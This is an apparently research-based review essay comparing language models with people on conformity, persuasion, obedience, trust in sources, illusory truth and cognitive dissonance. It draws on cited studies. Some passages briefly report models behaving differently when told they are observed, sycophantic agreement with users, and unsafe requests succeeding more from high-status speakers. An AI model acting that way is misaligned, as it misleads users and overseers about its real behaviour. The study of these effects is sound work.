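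This is good evidence that those models are sensitive to being observed, at least in this scenario. But the private preference was only a line in the prompt, so the model lost nothing by giving it up, whereas Asch's subjects had to contradict what they saw. The model may also take a mention of a performance review as a hint about what it is supposed to do. And since people in the training text often behave differently in public, a model could have learned to do the same without anything like a wish to fit in.

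### Taking away the speaker

In most conformity experiments, the prompt attributes a wrong answer to others and usually repeats it several times. A model might change its answer because a group disagrees with it, or only because the wrong answer is prominent in its context window. That prominence would be another hidden cue, and to rule it out an experimenter needs to repeat the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. None of the conformity studies above included that control.

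It appears in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), a study of six open models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, saw some inserted text, and answered again. In the main conditions, the text consisted of six lines stating the same wrong answer. Hu and Qu measured how often a model abandoned an answer that had been right:

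| Inserted text | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An answer that was not among the options | 15.2% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people in conversational language | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

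Unattributed text changed more answers than numbered people did, and about as many as named people. Only the expert panel clearly increased the effect, by 13 points. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options and let two of the models write freely, unattributed text still changed 75% of correct answers, and the experts added only about 2 points. If a researcher had tested only the numbered people, the 57.4% would have looked like strong conformity to a group.

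One possible objection is that the unattributed lines had an implied source, since a model might read "The answer is B" as a correction from the user, whom it has been trained to please. This could explain why, in a smaller comparison, one bare statement changed 92% of right answers, while a statement from one named speaker changed only 51%. However, the wrong answer also changed 68% of answers when it appeared inside a "corrupted log", which a model is unlikely to read as coming from the user. When Hu and Qu introduced the lines as an unrelated random string, the effect fell sharply but did not disappear. The models seem to treat almost any stated answer as evidence, and to give it somewhat less weight when the prompt gives them a reason to.

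A related experiment by some of the same researchers had a different result. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) gave four open models extra answers, either as plain text or as the views of six named people. They also tested repeating the claims six times without names, and found that attributing the claims to people mattered more than repeating them. The plain text was described as "other candidate answer text", which sounds more tentative than a flat statement that the answer is B. The models also wrote one to three sentences instead of choosing a letter. The size of the effect without a speaker therefore depends on the wording and the format, and one study cannot establish its size for all models.

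These results weaken some findings about persuasion more than others. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, GPT-4o mini complied more often when the promise came from Andrew Ng than when it came from Jim Smith. Repetition cannot explain that difference, because only the source of the promise changed. It could explain some of the compliance in both conditions, which is another reason to compare them instead of looking at the overall rate. The prompts also did not say that the study was about authority, so PsyAgentBench offers no direct evidence that the model was acting out a famous result.

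### Models compared with Asch's subjects

Llama 3.1 8B took part in four of these studies, and its behaviour varied widely. In the vote about fruit, it did not follow the others, whether the ballot was secret or public. In PsyAgentBench, it almost never followed them without an added personality. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, it followed an unlabelled group on at most 17% of the questions it could answer alone. In the experiments by Hu and Qu, it often abandoned right answers, even when no speaker was present. These differences must come largely from the tasks and prompts. For example, Hu and Qu pushed the wrong answer that was already most likely for each model, the kind that also swayed the frontier models most.

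A single rate of conformity is therefore not much use for comparing models with people. Asch's subjects yielded about a third of the time on an easy question, though nobody had mentioned a conformity experiment. Capable models yielded rarely or not at all on easy or clear-cut questions, and the one large exception, gpt-oss-120B, yielded often only when it was shown the name of the experiment. Capable models yielded much more on uncertain questions, where another opinion could be informative.

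Soffer and colleagues made a more revealing comparison by changing the make-up of the group. When one other person gave the right answer, conformity among Asch's subjects fell from about 32% to 5.5%. Across the 12 models, an ally made no significant difference (conformity was 13.3% without one and 14.1% with one). With an ally, the four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. When they answered without reasoning, the small and medium models mostly followed the wrong answer until nearly half or more of the seven participants disagreed with it.

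This looks more like counting answers than relief at no longer standing alone. But the models' conformity also depended on who was said to be answering. The researchers told each model that it belonged to an arbitrary Group Blue, then attributed the seven wrong answers to either Group Blue or Group Green. Conformity was 16.4% with Blue and 4.2% with Green. The answers and their number were the same in both cases, so the label caused the gap. An earlier experiment on people found a much larger gap in the same direction, with 58% conforming to their own group and 8% to another.

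## What is the human mechanism that a model would have to share?

Asch's subjects may have followed the group because they doubted their own eyes, or because they did not want to stand out. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about which processes produce conformity, persuasion and obedience in people. A researcher who claims that a model shares the human mechanism therefore has to say which proposed mechanism they mean, and at what level of description.

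### Information and approval

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced a distinction that psychologists still use. People yield to informational influence when they take what others say as evidence about reality. They yield to normative influence when they try to meet others' expectations, such as to win approval or avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, but a person can repeat a group's opinion without believing it, or believe an opponent without wanting to agree with him.

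Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students on a version of Asch's line task in which the other participants gave wrong answers on 24 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others copied an average of 7.08 of these errors, compared with 5.92 for students who answered anonymously behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights. People who judge the lines alone make less than one error on average, so most of the influence remained under anonymity. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were partly treating the answers as information, though some had not realised that their own answers were anonymous.

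Other students also worked behind partitions, but could win theatre tickets if their group made very few errors. They copied an average of 12.47 errors, even though each one reduced their group's chance of winning. Seven of these 15 students said they felt an obligation to the group, and nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition mentioned one. Deutsch and Gerard saw this as normative influence. But the students may also have assumed that people competing for a prize would answer more carefully, which would make the influence partly informational.

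Deutsch and Gerard noted that a trusted measuring machine can also change a person's judgement, though it exerts hardly any normative influence. *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022) used a similar contrast to separate the two kinds of influence. Sixty people estimated where a dot had appeared on a screen, rated their confidence and saw a partner's estimate. On half the trials they could revise their own estimate, and on the other half they watched the partner revise. A program simulated every partner, but participants believed some were human. Some partners moved their estimates a long way towards the participant's, and others hardly changed theirs.

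People with low confidence moved further towards their partner, whether they believed it was a human or a computer. People also moved further towards partners who had just given way to them, but only if they believed the partner was human. Perceived accuracy does not explain this reciprocity, because people did not rate the yielding human partners as more accurate than the stubborn ones. They rated their own performance below that of the stubborn human partners, which was a reason to follow those partners more, yet they followed them less.

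These results suggest that the two kinds of influence affect behaviour differently. Informational influence should grow as confidence falls, and it can come from a machine. Normative influence should depend on who the other party is and how they have behaved. Hu and Qu found that a wrong answer sways small models about as much when it has no speaker as when it comes from named people. This counts against a normative process in those models, but not against an informational one. They also found that an answer in a "corrupted log" still swayed the models. That is harder to reconcile with a humanlike informational process, since a sensible person would presumably give a corrupted log little weight.

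### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, published in 1986, concerns how closely people examine a message. Lumen Learning's *Attitudes and Persuasion* explains that, in this model, people who are motivated and able to think carefully take the central route and judge the arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's status. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* says that attitudes formed by the central route generally last longer, resist later persuasion better and predict behaviour better.

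Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 by asking students to consider a proposal for a compulsory final examination. Some students heard that it might start the following year, and others that it would not start for ten years, after they had left. The proposal came with strong or weak arguments, and its source was either an expert commission on higher education or a high-school class. Argument quality had more influence on students who might have to sit the examination, while the source's expertise had more influence on those who would not.

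Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that there is only one route to persuasion. In their view, an expert's endorsement is evidence, just as an argument is, and it usually has more effect on inattentive people because it is quick to read. When they made the information about the source long and complicated, it influenced people who cared about the issue more than people who didn't. Petty and Cacioppo's model can accommodate some of this, because careful thinkers in that model can treat expertise as an argument.

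If people do have two routes, a model that agrees whenever a claim comes with a credential might share a mechanism with an inattentive person but not with a careful one. To share the whole mechanism, the model would also need something that switches it from one route to the other. More time to reason might correspond to a person's ability to think carefully, but it is less clear what would correspond to a student's wish to avoid an examination.

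### Why people obey

The authority effect also has rival explanations. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 men followed the experimenter's instructions up to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Milgram proposed that people in a hierarchy can enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the men continued to the end, which fits the idea that the authority must be present to maintain this state.

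A 2016 experiment by Emilie Caspar and colleagues offers more direct support. Participants pressed a key that could give another person a mild shock, heard a tone, and estimated the delay between the two. They judged the delay to be longer when an experimenter had told them what to do than when they had chosen freely. People usually perceive a shorter delay when they feel they have caused an outcome, so the orders may have weakened that feeling.

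Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher believe Milgram's volunteers were much less passive than this. In their account, called engaged followership, people obey when they identify with an authority's cause, which for Milgram's volunteers was science. Milgram's experimenter had four scripted prompts for volunteers who hesitated, and the last was the most clearly an order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in the 2000s, everyone who reached that prompt refused to continue.

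These people had already resisted three prompts, so they might have refused whatever came next. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem by giving each person only one kind of prompt. In their online task, people had to choose negative words to describe increasingly pleasant groups. Appeals to the needs of the research kept people going longer than orders did. This is good evidence that a shared purpose can motivate obedience, though the task was far less distressing than appearing to electrocute someone.

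Two of the pressures in Omar and colleagues' clinical experiment, the superior's order and the assurance that someone else would take responsibility, are suited to testing the theory of the agentic state. Testing engaged followership would require something different, such as a request that appealed to the hospital's mission. The small effect of a superior's order on those models therefore does not show how strongly they would respond to such an appeal.

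### Brain studies of conformity

*Neurobiological Correlates of Social Conformity and Independence During Mental Rotation* (Berns, Chappelow and colleagues, 2005) used brain scans to test whether a group changes what people see or only what they decide to say. The researchers asked 33 volunteers whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Before answering, the volunteers sometimes saw answers from four actors posing as participants, or from four computers.

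Volunteers made errors on 13.8% of trials when they saw no other answers, 32% when the computers were wrong and 41% when the actors were wrong. The computers therefore raised the error rate by about two-thirds as much as the actors did. Areas at the back of the brain involved in vision and spatial tasks were more active when volunteers conformed to the actors than when they conformed to the computers. Berns and colleagues found no such difference in the frontal areas they associated with conscious decisions, and inferred that conformity had partly altered perception.

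The inference is uncertain, because these areas might also become more active when people look harder at a puzzling picture. Berns and colleagues considered this and found no sign of extra attention to the group's answers before the drawings appeared. In a questionnaire afterwards, only 3.4% of participants said they had ever given an answer they were sure was wrong in order to match the group. But the task was much harder than Asch's, so participants would often have had good reason to doubt themselves.

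Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, proposed a different mechanism, in which people learn to conform much as they learn which actions bring rewards. Participants rated the attractiveness of faces and then learned how a group had supposedly rated them. Disagreement with the group produced a brain response like a prediction error, the signal that occurs when a reward is larger or smaller than expected. A larger response predicted that a participant would later move their rating closer to the group's.

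*Downregulation of the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Prevents Social Conformity*, a follow-up by Klucharev, Munneke and colleagues with 49 women, used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in one of the areas involved. The women rated 222 faces on an eight-point scale, saw the group's ratings and later rated the faces again. After sham stimulation or stimulation of another area, their ratings moved towards the group's by an average of 0.33 to 0.38 points. After stimulation of the target area, they moved by 0.20 to 0.24 points. Because the experiment altered brain activity, it provides stronger evidence than a scan that the area contributes to conformity.

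Part of the apparent conformity in this task is a statistical artefact. A person who rates a face unusually high will probably rate it lower the second time, and the group's rating is also more likely to be below that first rating. In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) ran the task with 54 women but showed the group's ratings to only half of them. The other half also appeared to conform to the group's ratings, even though they had never seen them. The effect was larger in the women who saw the ratings, so some of the conformity was real. The artefact should affect all the stimulation groups in the earlier experiment about equally, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

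The evidence for a link to reward is weaker. Levorsen, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the reinforcement learning hypothesis of social conformity*, scanned 25 people during a conformity task and a reward-learning task. Some of the same brain regions responded in both tasks, but the detailed patterns of activity were largely different.

Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, had 359 people gamble in groups of three. Each player chose between two shapes, then saw the other players' choices and what both shapes paid. Mauter and Liljeholm compared two rules by which a player might update the value $V$ of a shape:

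$$\text{Agreement as reward:}\quad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(m + \gamma c - V)$$

$$\text{Copying:}\quad V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(m - V_m) + \beta\,(c - V_c)$$

Here $m$ is the money the shape paid, $c$ is the number of other players who agreed on it, and $\gamma$ is how much their agreement is worth to the player. In the copying rule, $V_m$ and $V_c$ are separate running estimates for money and agreement, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the player learns from each. The copying rule predicted the players' choices better. If agreement had been rewarding, players should also have come to like the colours that appeared when everyone agreed. They did not, although players who kept their winnings came to like the colours that appeared when they won.

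At least some human conformity may therefore be a kind of copying that needs no feeling of reward. Such conformity would be closer to what the imitation account describes in models, but still different. The gamblers copied choices that other people had just made, whereas a model that relies on surface imitation reproduces responses it learned from text long before the conversation.

### An expert's advice at three levels

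These theories don't all describe the same aspect of behaviour, and Marr's three levels (function, steps and material) help distinguish them. Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices, because addition gives the right total in whatever order the goods arrive. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry. At the implementational level, it might consist of metal wheels or transistors.

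Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and a pharmacist says yes. At the computational level, the task is to combine the advice with what the person already believes. If a source is right with probability $r$, whatever the true answer, probability theory gives this rule:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

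Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the combination was safe should raise this to 79% if the pharmacist says it is safe and is right 90% of the time. The same advice from a bus passenger who is right 55% of the time should raise it only to 34%. A person and a model match at this level if both give more weight to more reliable sources, even if neither calculates anything like these numbers.

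At the algorithmic level, one way to produce this behaviour is to estimate the source's reliability from their training, record and motives, and weigh the advice by it. A shortcut is to agree with anyone in a white coat. Both methods lead a customer to trust the pharmacist about medicines, but a customer using the shortcut would also trust the pharmacist about mortgages and ignore a toxicologist in jeans. According to the two-route theory, people use both methods, so a model could match human behaviour in the pharmacy by using either one, or a third method that no person uses.

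The implementational level concerns what happens in the brain. In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010) found that when people agreed with two expert reviewers about music, activity increased in part of the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that also responds when people receive something they value. A language model has no striatum, so the lack of a match at this level doesn't count against a shared algorithm. The brain scans also don't show which algorithm people use, because the ventral striatum responds to novelty and to unpleasant events too, as Mauter and Liljeholm point out.

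Trusting reliable sources is sensible for anyone with limited knowledge, human or not. Many different algorithms would produce this behaviour, so finding it in both people and models is only weak evidence that they share an algorithm. Several models in Wang's auditing experiment favoured critics with no stake in the result, but a good nonhuman method of judging advice would do the same.

Habits that do not improve accuracy are more informative. In Mahmoodi and colleagues' experiment, people deferred to human partners who had deferred to them, but did not do the same for computers. A system designed only to judge advice well would not need to make that distinction. If a model also made it under conditions that its training text did not describe, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than sensible trust in experts.

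## Do the same things persuade models and people?

Two readers might each accept half of the arguments they see without ever accepting the same one. Their average acceptance rates would be identical, and they could be distinguished only by their behavioural signatures, the patterns of conditions that strengthen, weaken or abolish an effect. The signature of cognitive dissonance in people, for example, includes a larger change in attitude after acting by choice than after following orders.

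In *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, Taylor, Bastos and colleagues recommend comparing errors and biases as well as success rates, in both animals and machines. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* argues that pigeons and monkeys probably solve a matching task in the same way, partly because the finer details of their performance match. It warns that similar-looking graphs alone would not show this.

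Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, describe a language model that ended debates with beliefs similar to people's but probably wasn't persuaded in the same way. They gave the model a person's starting beliefs on a topic and had GPT-5 argue with it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's final beliefs differed from the real participant's by 0.145 on average, about the same as the difference between that participant and another with similar starting beliefs (0.151). But across 27 topics, the model's beliefs moved more when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true (or false) than when GPT-5 gave arguments. In one debate about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the model by less than one percentage point, while bare assertion moved it by 89. Moore and colleagues did not test bare assertion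 on people, but it would be surprising if it worked better than arguments.

### The ChangeMyView comparison

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the successful reply a delta (Δ). In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compiled 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one earned a delta. They excluded deltas that came only after a longer exchange.

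Chen and colleagues showed each reply separately to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They told each model that it had written the original post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. The models had not held these opinions beforehand, and the researchers did not measure any opinion before and after the reply. The experiment therefore tests how well models judge whether a view would change, not whether their own views change.

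Chen and colleagues measured agreement with the posters by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so chance agreement is 50% however many replies a model accepts. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, so the models agreed with the posters on about 54% to 59% of replies.

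The models made different kinds of error. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had persuaded the posters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had not. Even so, the models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest value was slightly above the highest kappa between any model and the posters.

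Noise in the human data could explain much of this. Each delta records one person's reaction, which may depend on experiences that the post doesn't mention. Chen and colleagues did not ask other people to judge the same replies, so we don't know whether a second person would have agreed with the poster much more than GPT-5.5 did.

Noise is a poor explanation for the differences in what persuaded each group, because it tends to weaken a pattern rather than reverse it. The table gives odds ratios for features of the replies. A ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade, and a ratio below 1 means they were less likely to.

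| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that the original post did not use | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models both favoured long replies with links. But when a reply brought in new material, people were more likely to change their minds, while models were less likely to say they had changed theirs. These are correlations in ordinary forum posts, so the cause may be something that tends to accompany new material, but people and models must still have responded differently to it.

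Replies that relied only on emotional appeals also worked less well on models, persuading 24% of them on average compared with 42% of posters. Only about 60 replies (1% of the data) were of this kind, so the human figure could be off by roughly 12 points either way.

Chen and colleagues then asked the models to judge the same replies as outside observers. All eight predicted less persuasion than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same answer from both perspectives for only 41% of replies. People usually err in the other direction, believing persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

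### Experts, friends and other models

Meincke and Shapiro, who worked on the Wharton experiments, told Dolan that a survey of people sways a model but a survey of AIs does not. They gave no figures. A model that ignored machines completely would not be especially humanlike, since computers also swayed the people in the brain-scanning study by Berns and colleagues.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested the effect of the source more systematically. They gave four models yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and morality, 300 of each. They told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half the time for every source, so the experts were no more reliable than the friends or other models.

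When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer, the models followed experts 37% of the time on reading comprehension, 39% on reasoning and 64% on morality. They followed other language models 16%, 16% and 39% of the time. The figures for friends were within two points of those for language models.

Answers from other models did have an effect. Without advice, the four models got only 4% to 12% of the reading and reasoning questions wrong. Bajaj and Tiganj could also see the probabilities that Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four, gave to each answer on the reading questions. Nine mistaken language models raised the odds of the wrong answer about 40-fold on average (a shift of 3.7 in log-odds), compared with about 10-fold for nine mistaken friends and nearly 3,000-fold for nine mistaken experts. As in the conformity experiments, a large change in the odds may leave a confident model's answer unchanged,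 so a survey of AIs could shift a model's probabilities without changing how often it complies.

In a second experiment, a human and another language model gave the model under test opposite answers. When the model changed its original answer, it sided with the human in 81% to 95% of cases if the human was an expert, depending on the type of question. If the human was a friend, it did so in only 28% to 40% of cases and otherwise sided with the other language model.

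These four models therefore seem to respond to expertise much more than to whether a source is human. Preferring a language model to a friend may be sensible on reading comprehension, where language models do well. Bajaj and Tiganj did not include an AI described as an expert, which would have separated the effect of expertise from that of being human more cleanly, and they did not test human participants.

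Claims of expertise don't always persuade people either. In 32 debates between people and GPT-5, Moore and colleagues found that people were persuaded less when GPT-5 relied more on credentials and authority. The result was barely statistically significant, but 750 debates from an earlier study showed the same tendency. An experiment that compares models with people needs to give both the same source, since an expert's word and a chatbot's claim to expertise may have opposite effects.

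Models and people also respond to a source's confidence in partly similar ways. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models conformed more when the other participants sounded confident, as people do. But uncertain wording also increased conformity in two model families, Mistral and Qwen2.

### Resistance to obvious tactics

Persuasion can backfire when people notice the tactic. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models also resist tactics they detect. To put a model under time pressure, the pair had to hide a countdown to a scheduled reboot in a long list of dull information.

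If a tactic works on a model when hidden but fails when obvious, that is a more distinctive sign of shared mechanism than if it simply works. But a model could also learn this pattern from training to refuse manipulative requests, or from stories in which someone sees through a salesman. Testing the tactic with harmless requests would help rule out the first explanation, because safety training gives a model little reason to refuse them, whereas a person who spots a fake deadline may refuse even a small favour out of irritation.

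### Status and pronouns

In studies of small groups, leaders say "we" more often and "I" less often than other members. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, looked for this pattern in six models. They gave the models roles such as school principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef, and simulated conversations between them.

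Four of the six models showed the human pattern. Words like "I" and "my" fell from 2.3% of what GPT-4.1 wrote in the lower-status role to 1.7% in the higher-status role, while words like "we" and "our" rose from 2.9% to 3.7%. Qwen 2.5 7B and one of Microsoft's Phi models showed no difference between the roles.

People also adapt their use of small words, such as articles and prepositions, to the person they are talking to, and the person of lower status usually adapts more. Vijjini and colleagues checked eight categories of such words. The four open models adapted in six or seven on average, but the lower-status speaker did not adapt significantly more than the higher-status speaker. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 adapted in about four categories, roughly what we would expect by chance.

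In all six models, a speaker was also more persuasive in the higher-status role, by between 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points. Requests for unsafe content succeeded slightly more often when they came from the higher-status speaker. The experiment always swapped both roles together, so the effect might come from the persuader's high rank or from the listener's low rank. GPT-5 was used to classify which speakers had been persuaded, and its classifications matched those of human raters only about 80% of the time.

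When GPT-5 was instructed to show no authority bias, persuasion fell from 16% to 1.6% for lower-status speakers and from 18% to 1.8% for higher-status ones. The instruction nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups, but it also eliminated most persuasion. By contrast, a person trying to ignore rank would presumably still listen to arguments.

### Repetition and belief

One of the earliest comparisons of signatures found a very close match between people and a language model. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) studied the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable because they have seen it before. They tested 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3, using 100 statements written for the study.

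Having seen a statement before raised its truth rating by about 0.26 points on a six-point scale in people and 0.54 points in GPT-3. Neither people nor GPT-3 rated repeated statements as more interesting, important or cheerful. The effect on truth ratings also disappeared in both if they had rated the statement's truth when they first saw it.

The last match may come from different processes in GPT-3 and in people. GPT-3's prompt included its earlier ratings, so it could repeat an earlier truth rating and show no increase, whereas people had to rely on memory.

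Repetition affects newer models differently. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) presented the same statements as posts in a simulated social media feed. On a seven-point scale, repetition raised the truth ratings of Google's Gemma 3 4B by 0.98 points, more than its ratings of importance (0.61) or sentiment (0.70). Qwen2.5 7B's importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements slightly truer but less interesting, important and cheerful. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings showed no effect.

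Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a genuine illusory truth effect because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. But the other ratings did not rise in Griffin and colleagues' human participants, so Gemma's pattern differs from the human one. No people took the newer test, and its different procedure might explain some of the difference.

Griffin and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with more than 7,000 people in 15 countries who had read versions of a news article about the economy. Blaming immigrants made the article less persuasive to people, which surprised the researchers who ran the human study. It also made the article less persuasive to GPT-3, but the effect was about eight times as large. In the human study, blaming politicians or immigrants affected people's willingness to take political action differently depending on how deprived they felt. GPT-3 showed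 no such difference, although its prompt described how deprived each simulated reader felt.

### A prediction about capacity

Researchers can also derive a signature from a theory about why people behave as they do. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* does this for shopping decisions. It starts from a theory by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues in which the value of a product with quality $q$ and price $p$ is

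$$u = \alpha_Q\,q - \alpha_P\,p$$

The weights $\alpha_Q$ and $\alpha_P$ depend on context. In a farm shop, a person may see jam as a treat and focus more on quality, but in a convenience store the same person may see it as a staple and focus more on price. In the theory, these shifts occur partly because people have limited attention. If a similar limit causes context effects in models, larger models and models that reason before answering should show smaller effects.

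Across 12 models, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the purchase was described as a treat or an upgrade as when it was described as routine. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to context. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. Reasoning did not reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models and increased it in two.

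The weights given to quality and price did not change as the theory predicts either. A context that suggests a treat should make a buyer care more about quality and less about price. Both changes occurred in only 26% of combinations of model and context, about the 25% we would expect if each change were an independent coin toss.

This is fairly good evidence against one explanation of context effects in models, but weaker evidence about how models differ from people. No human group answered the same questions, and the theory could be wrong about people. A larger network is also not necessarily equivalent to a person with more attention to spare.

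Persuasion fits the capacity prediction somewhat better. Vijjini and colleagues found that the advantage of high status shrank from 6.1 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 1.6 points in the 70B version, and also shrank with size in the Qwen and Mistral families. Soffer and colleagues found that conformity halved when models reasoned before answering. People who can think carefully also tend to rely less on cues such as status. But a larger model, or one that reasons first, may just be more confident in its answer, which would make it harder to persuade by any process.

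### What imitation would also predict

Surface imitation could explain many of these matches as well as a shared mechanism could. A model could learn from text to trust confident speakers, or to say "we" when it is in charge, just as it could learn to defer to experts. The match in pronouns is especially weak evidence, because training a model to predict text rewards it directly for using words as often as people do.

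The reaction to blaming immigrants is a little more informative, because the theory behind the human study predicted the opposite. A model that only applied the textbook account would have been wrong. But a model could still have learned from ordinary writing that many readers object to articles that blame immigrants.

The mismatches are also evidence against some kinds of imitation. The ChangeMyView threads are public and at least ten years old, so many of them may be in the models' training text. A model that recalled who had awarded a delta should have agreed with the posters far more than 59% of the time. A model that had accurately learned which arguments change people's minds should at least have favoured new material, as the posters did.

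The idea that a model plays a character explains the ChangeMyView results better. All eight models accepted more arguments when the prompt cast them as the poster than when it cast them as outside observers. Chen and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. An agreeable assistant would concede more readily when someone argues with it directly. The assistant character may not necessarily weigh arguments as the original posters did, even when the prompt tells the model to speak as one of them.

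## Did GPT-4o show cognitive dissonance?

In 2025, psychologists argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* over whether GPT-4o had shown cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people supposedly feel when their actions contradict their attitudes. Lehr and colleagues had the model write essays about the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Its ratings of Putin moved towards the view in its essay, and moved further when the prompt offered a choice of essay. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that the text in the conversation could explain the result without any dissonance. The role of choice is important to the dispute because many psychologists consider choice essential to the effect in people.

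### Why writing an essay might change a person's mind

Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* retells his example of a smoker who learns that smoking is harmful. The smoker could quit, but may find it easier to doubt the evidence or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who smokes.

In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith gave people the dull task of turning pegs on a board, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the task more favourably. Festinger argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie. People paid $1 lacked that excuse, so they reduced the conflict between what they had said and what they thought by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

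Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of pay. In the usual version of this method, called induced compliance, students write in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse and tells the others to write. Dissonance theory predicts that the students with a choice will move further towards the position they defended, because the others can attribute their behaviour to the instruction.

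Daryl Bem thought that discomfort wasn't needed to explain attitude change. In his self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes from what they do and the situation they do it in, much as an observer would. His theory also predicts an effect of choice, since an essay written freely is better evidence of the writer's opinion than one written under orders. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists came to see Bem's theory as suited to people whose attitude is vague to begin with, and Festinger's to people who act against an attitude they clearly hold.

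### The essays about Putin

In their first study, Lehr and colleagues ran 150 conversations with GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive essay about Putin in 50 of them, a negative one in another 50, and a control essay about the normal distribution in the rest. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful. After the essay, they introduced an "unrelated task", which was to rate Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision on seven-point scales. They told GPT-4o to base its answers on its "broad knowledge of Putin and the world" and not on the previous task.

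The researchers combined the four ratings and standardised them, so that 0 is the average for the whole study and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The average score was 1.04 after a positive essay, 0.00 after a control essay and −1.03 after a negative one. The essay evidently still influenced the ratings, even though GPT-4o had been told to disregard it.

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In half of the conversations, GPT-4o had the same free choice as before, and in the other half it had to write a particular essay.

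| Essay | Average rating when ordered | Average rating when chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

To express the size of these differences, Lehr and colleagues used Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

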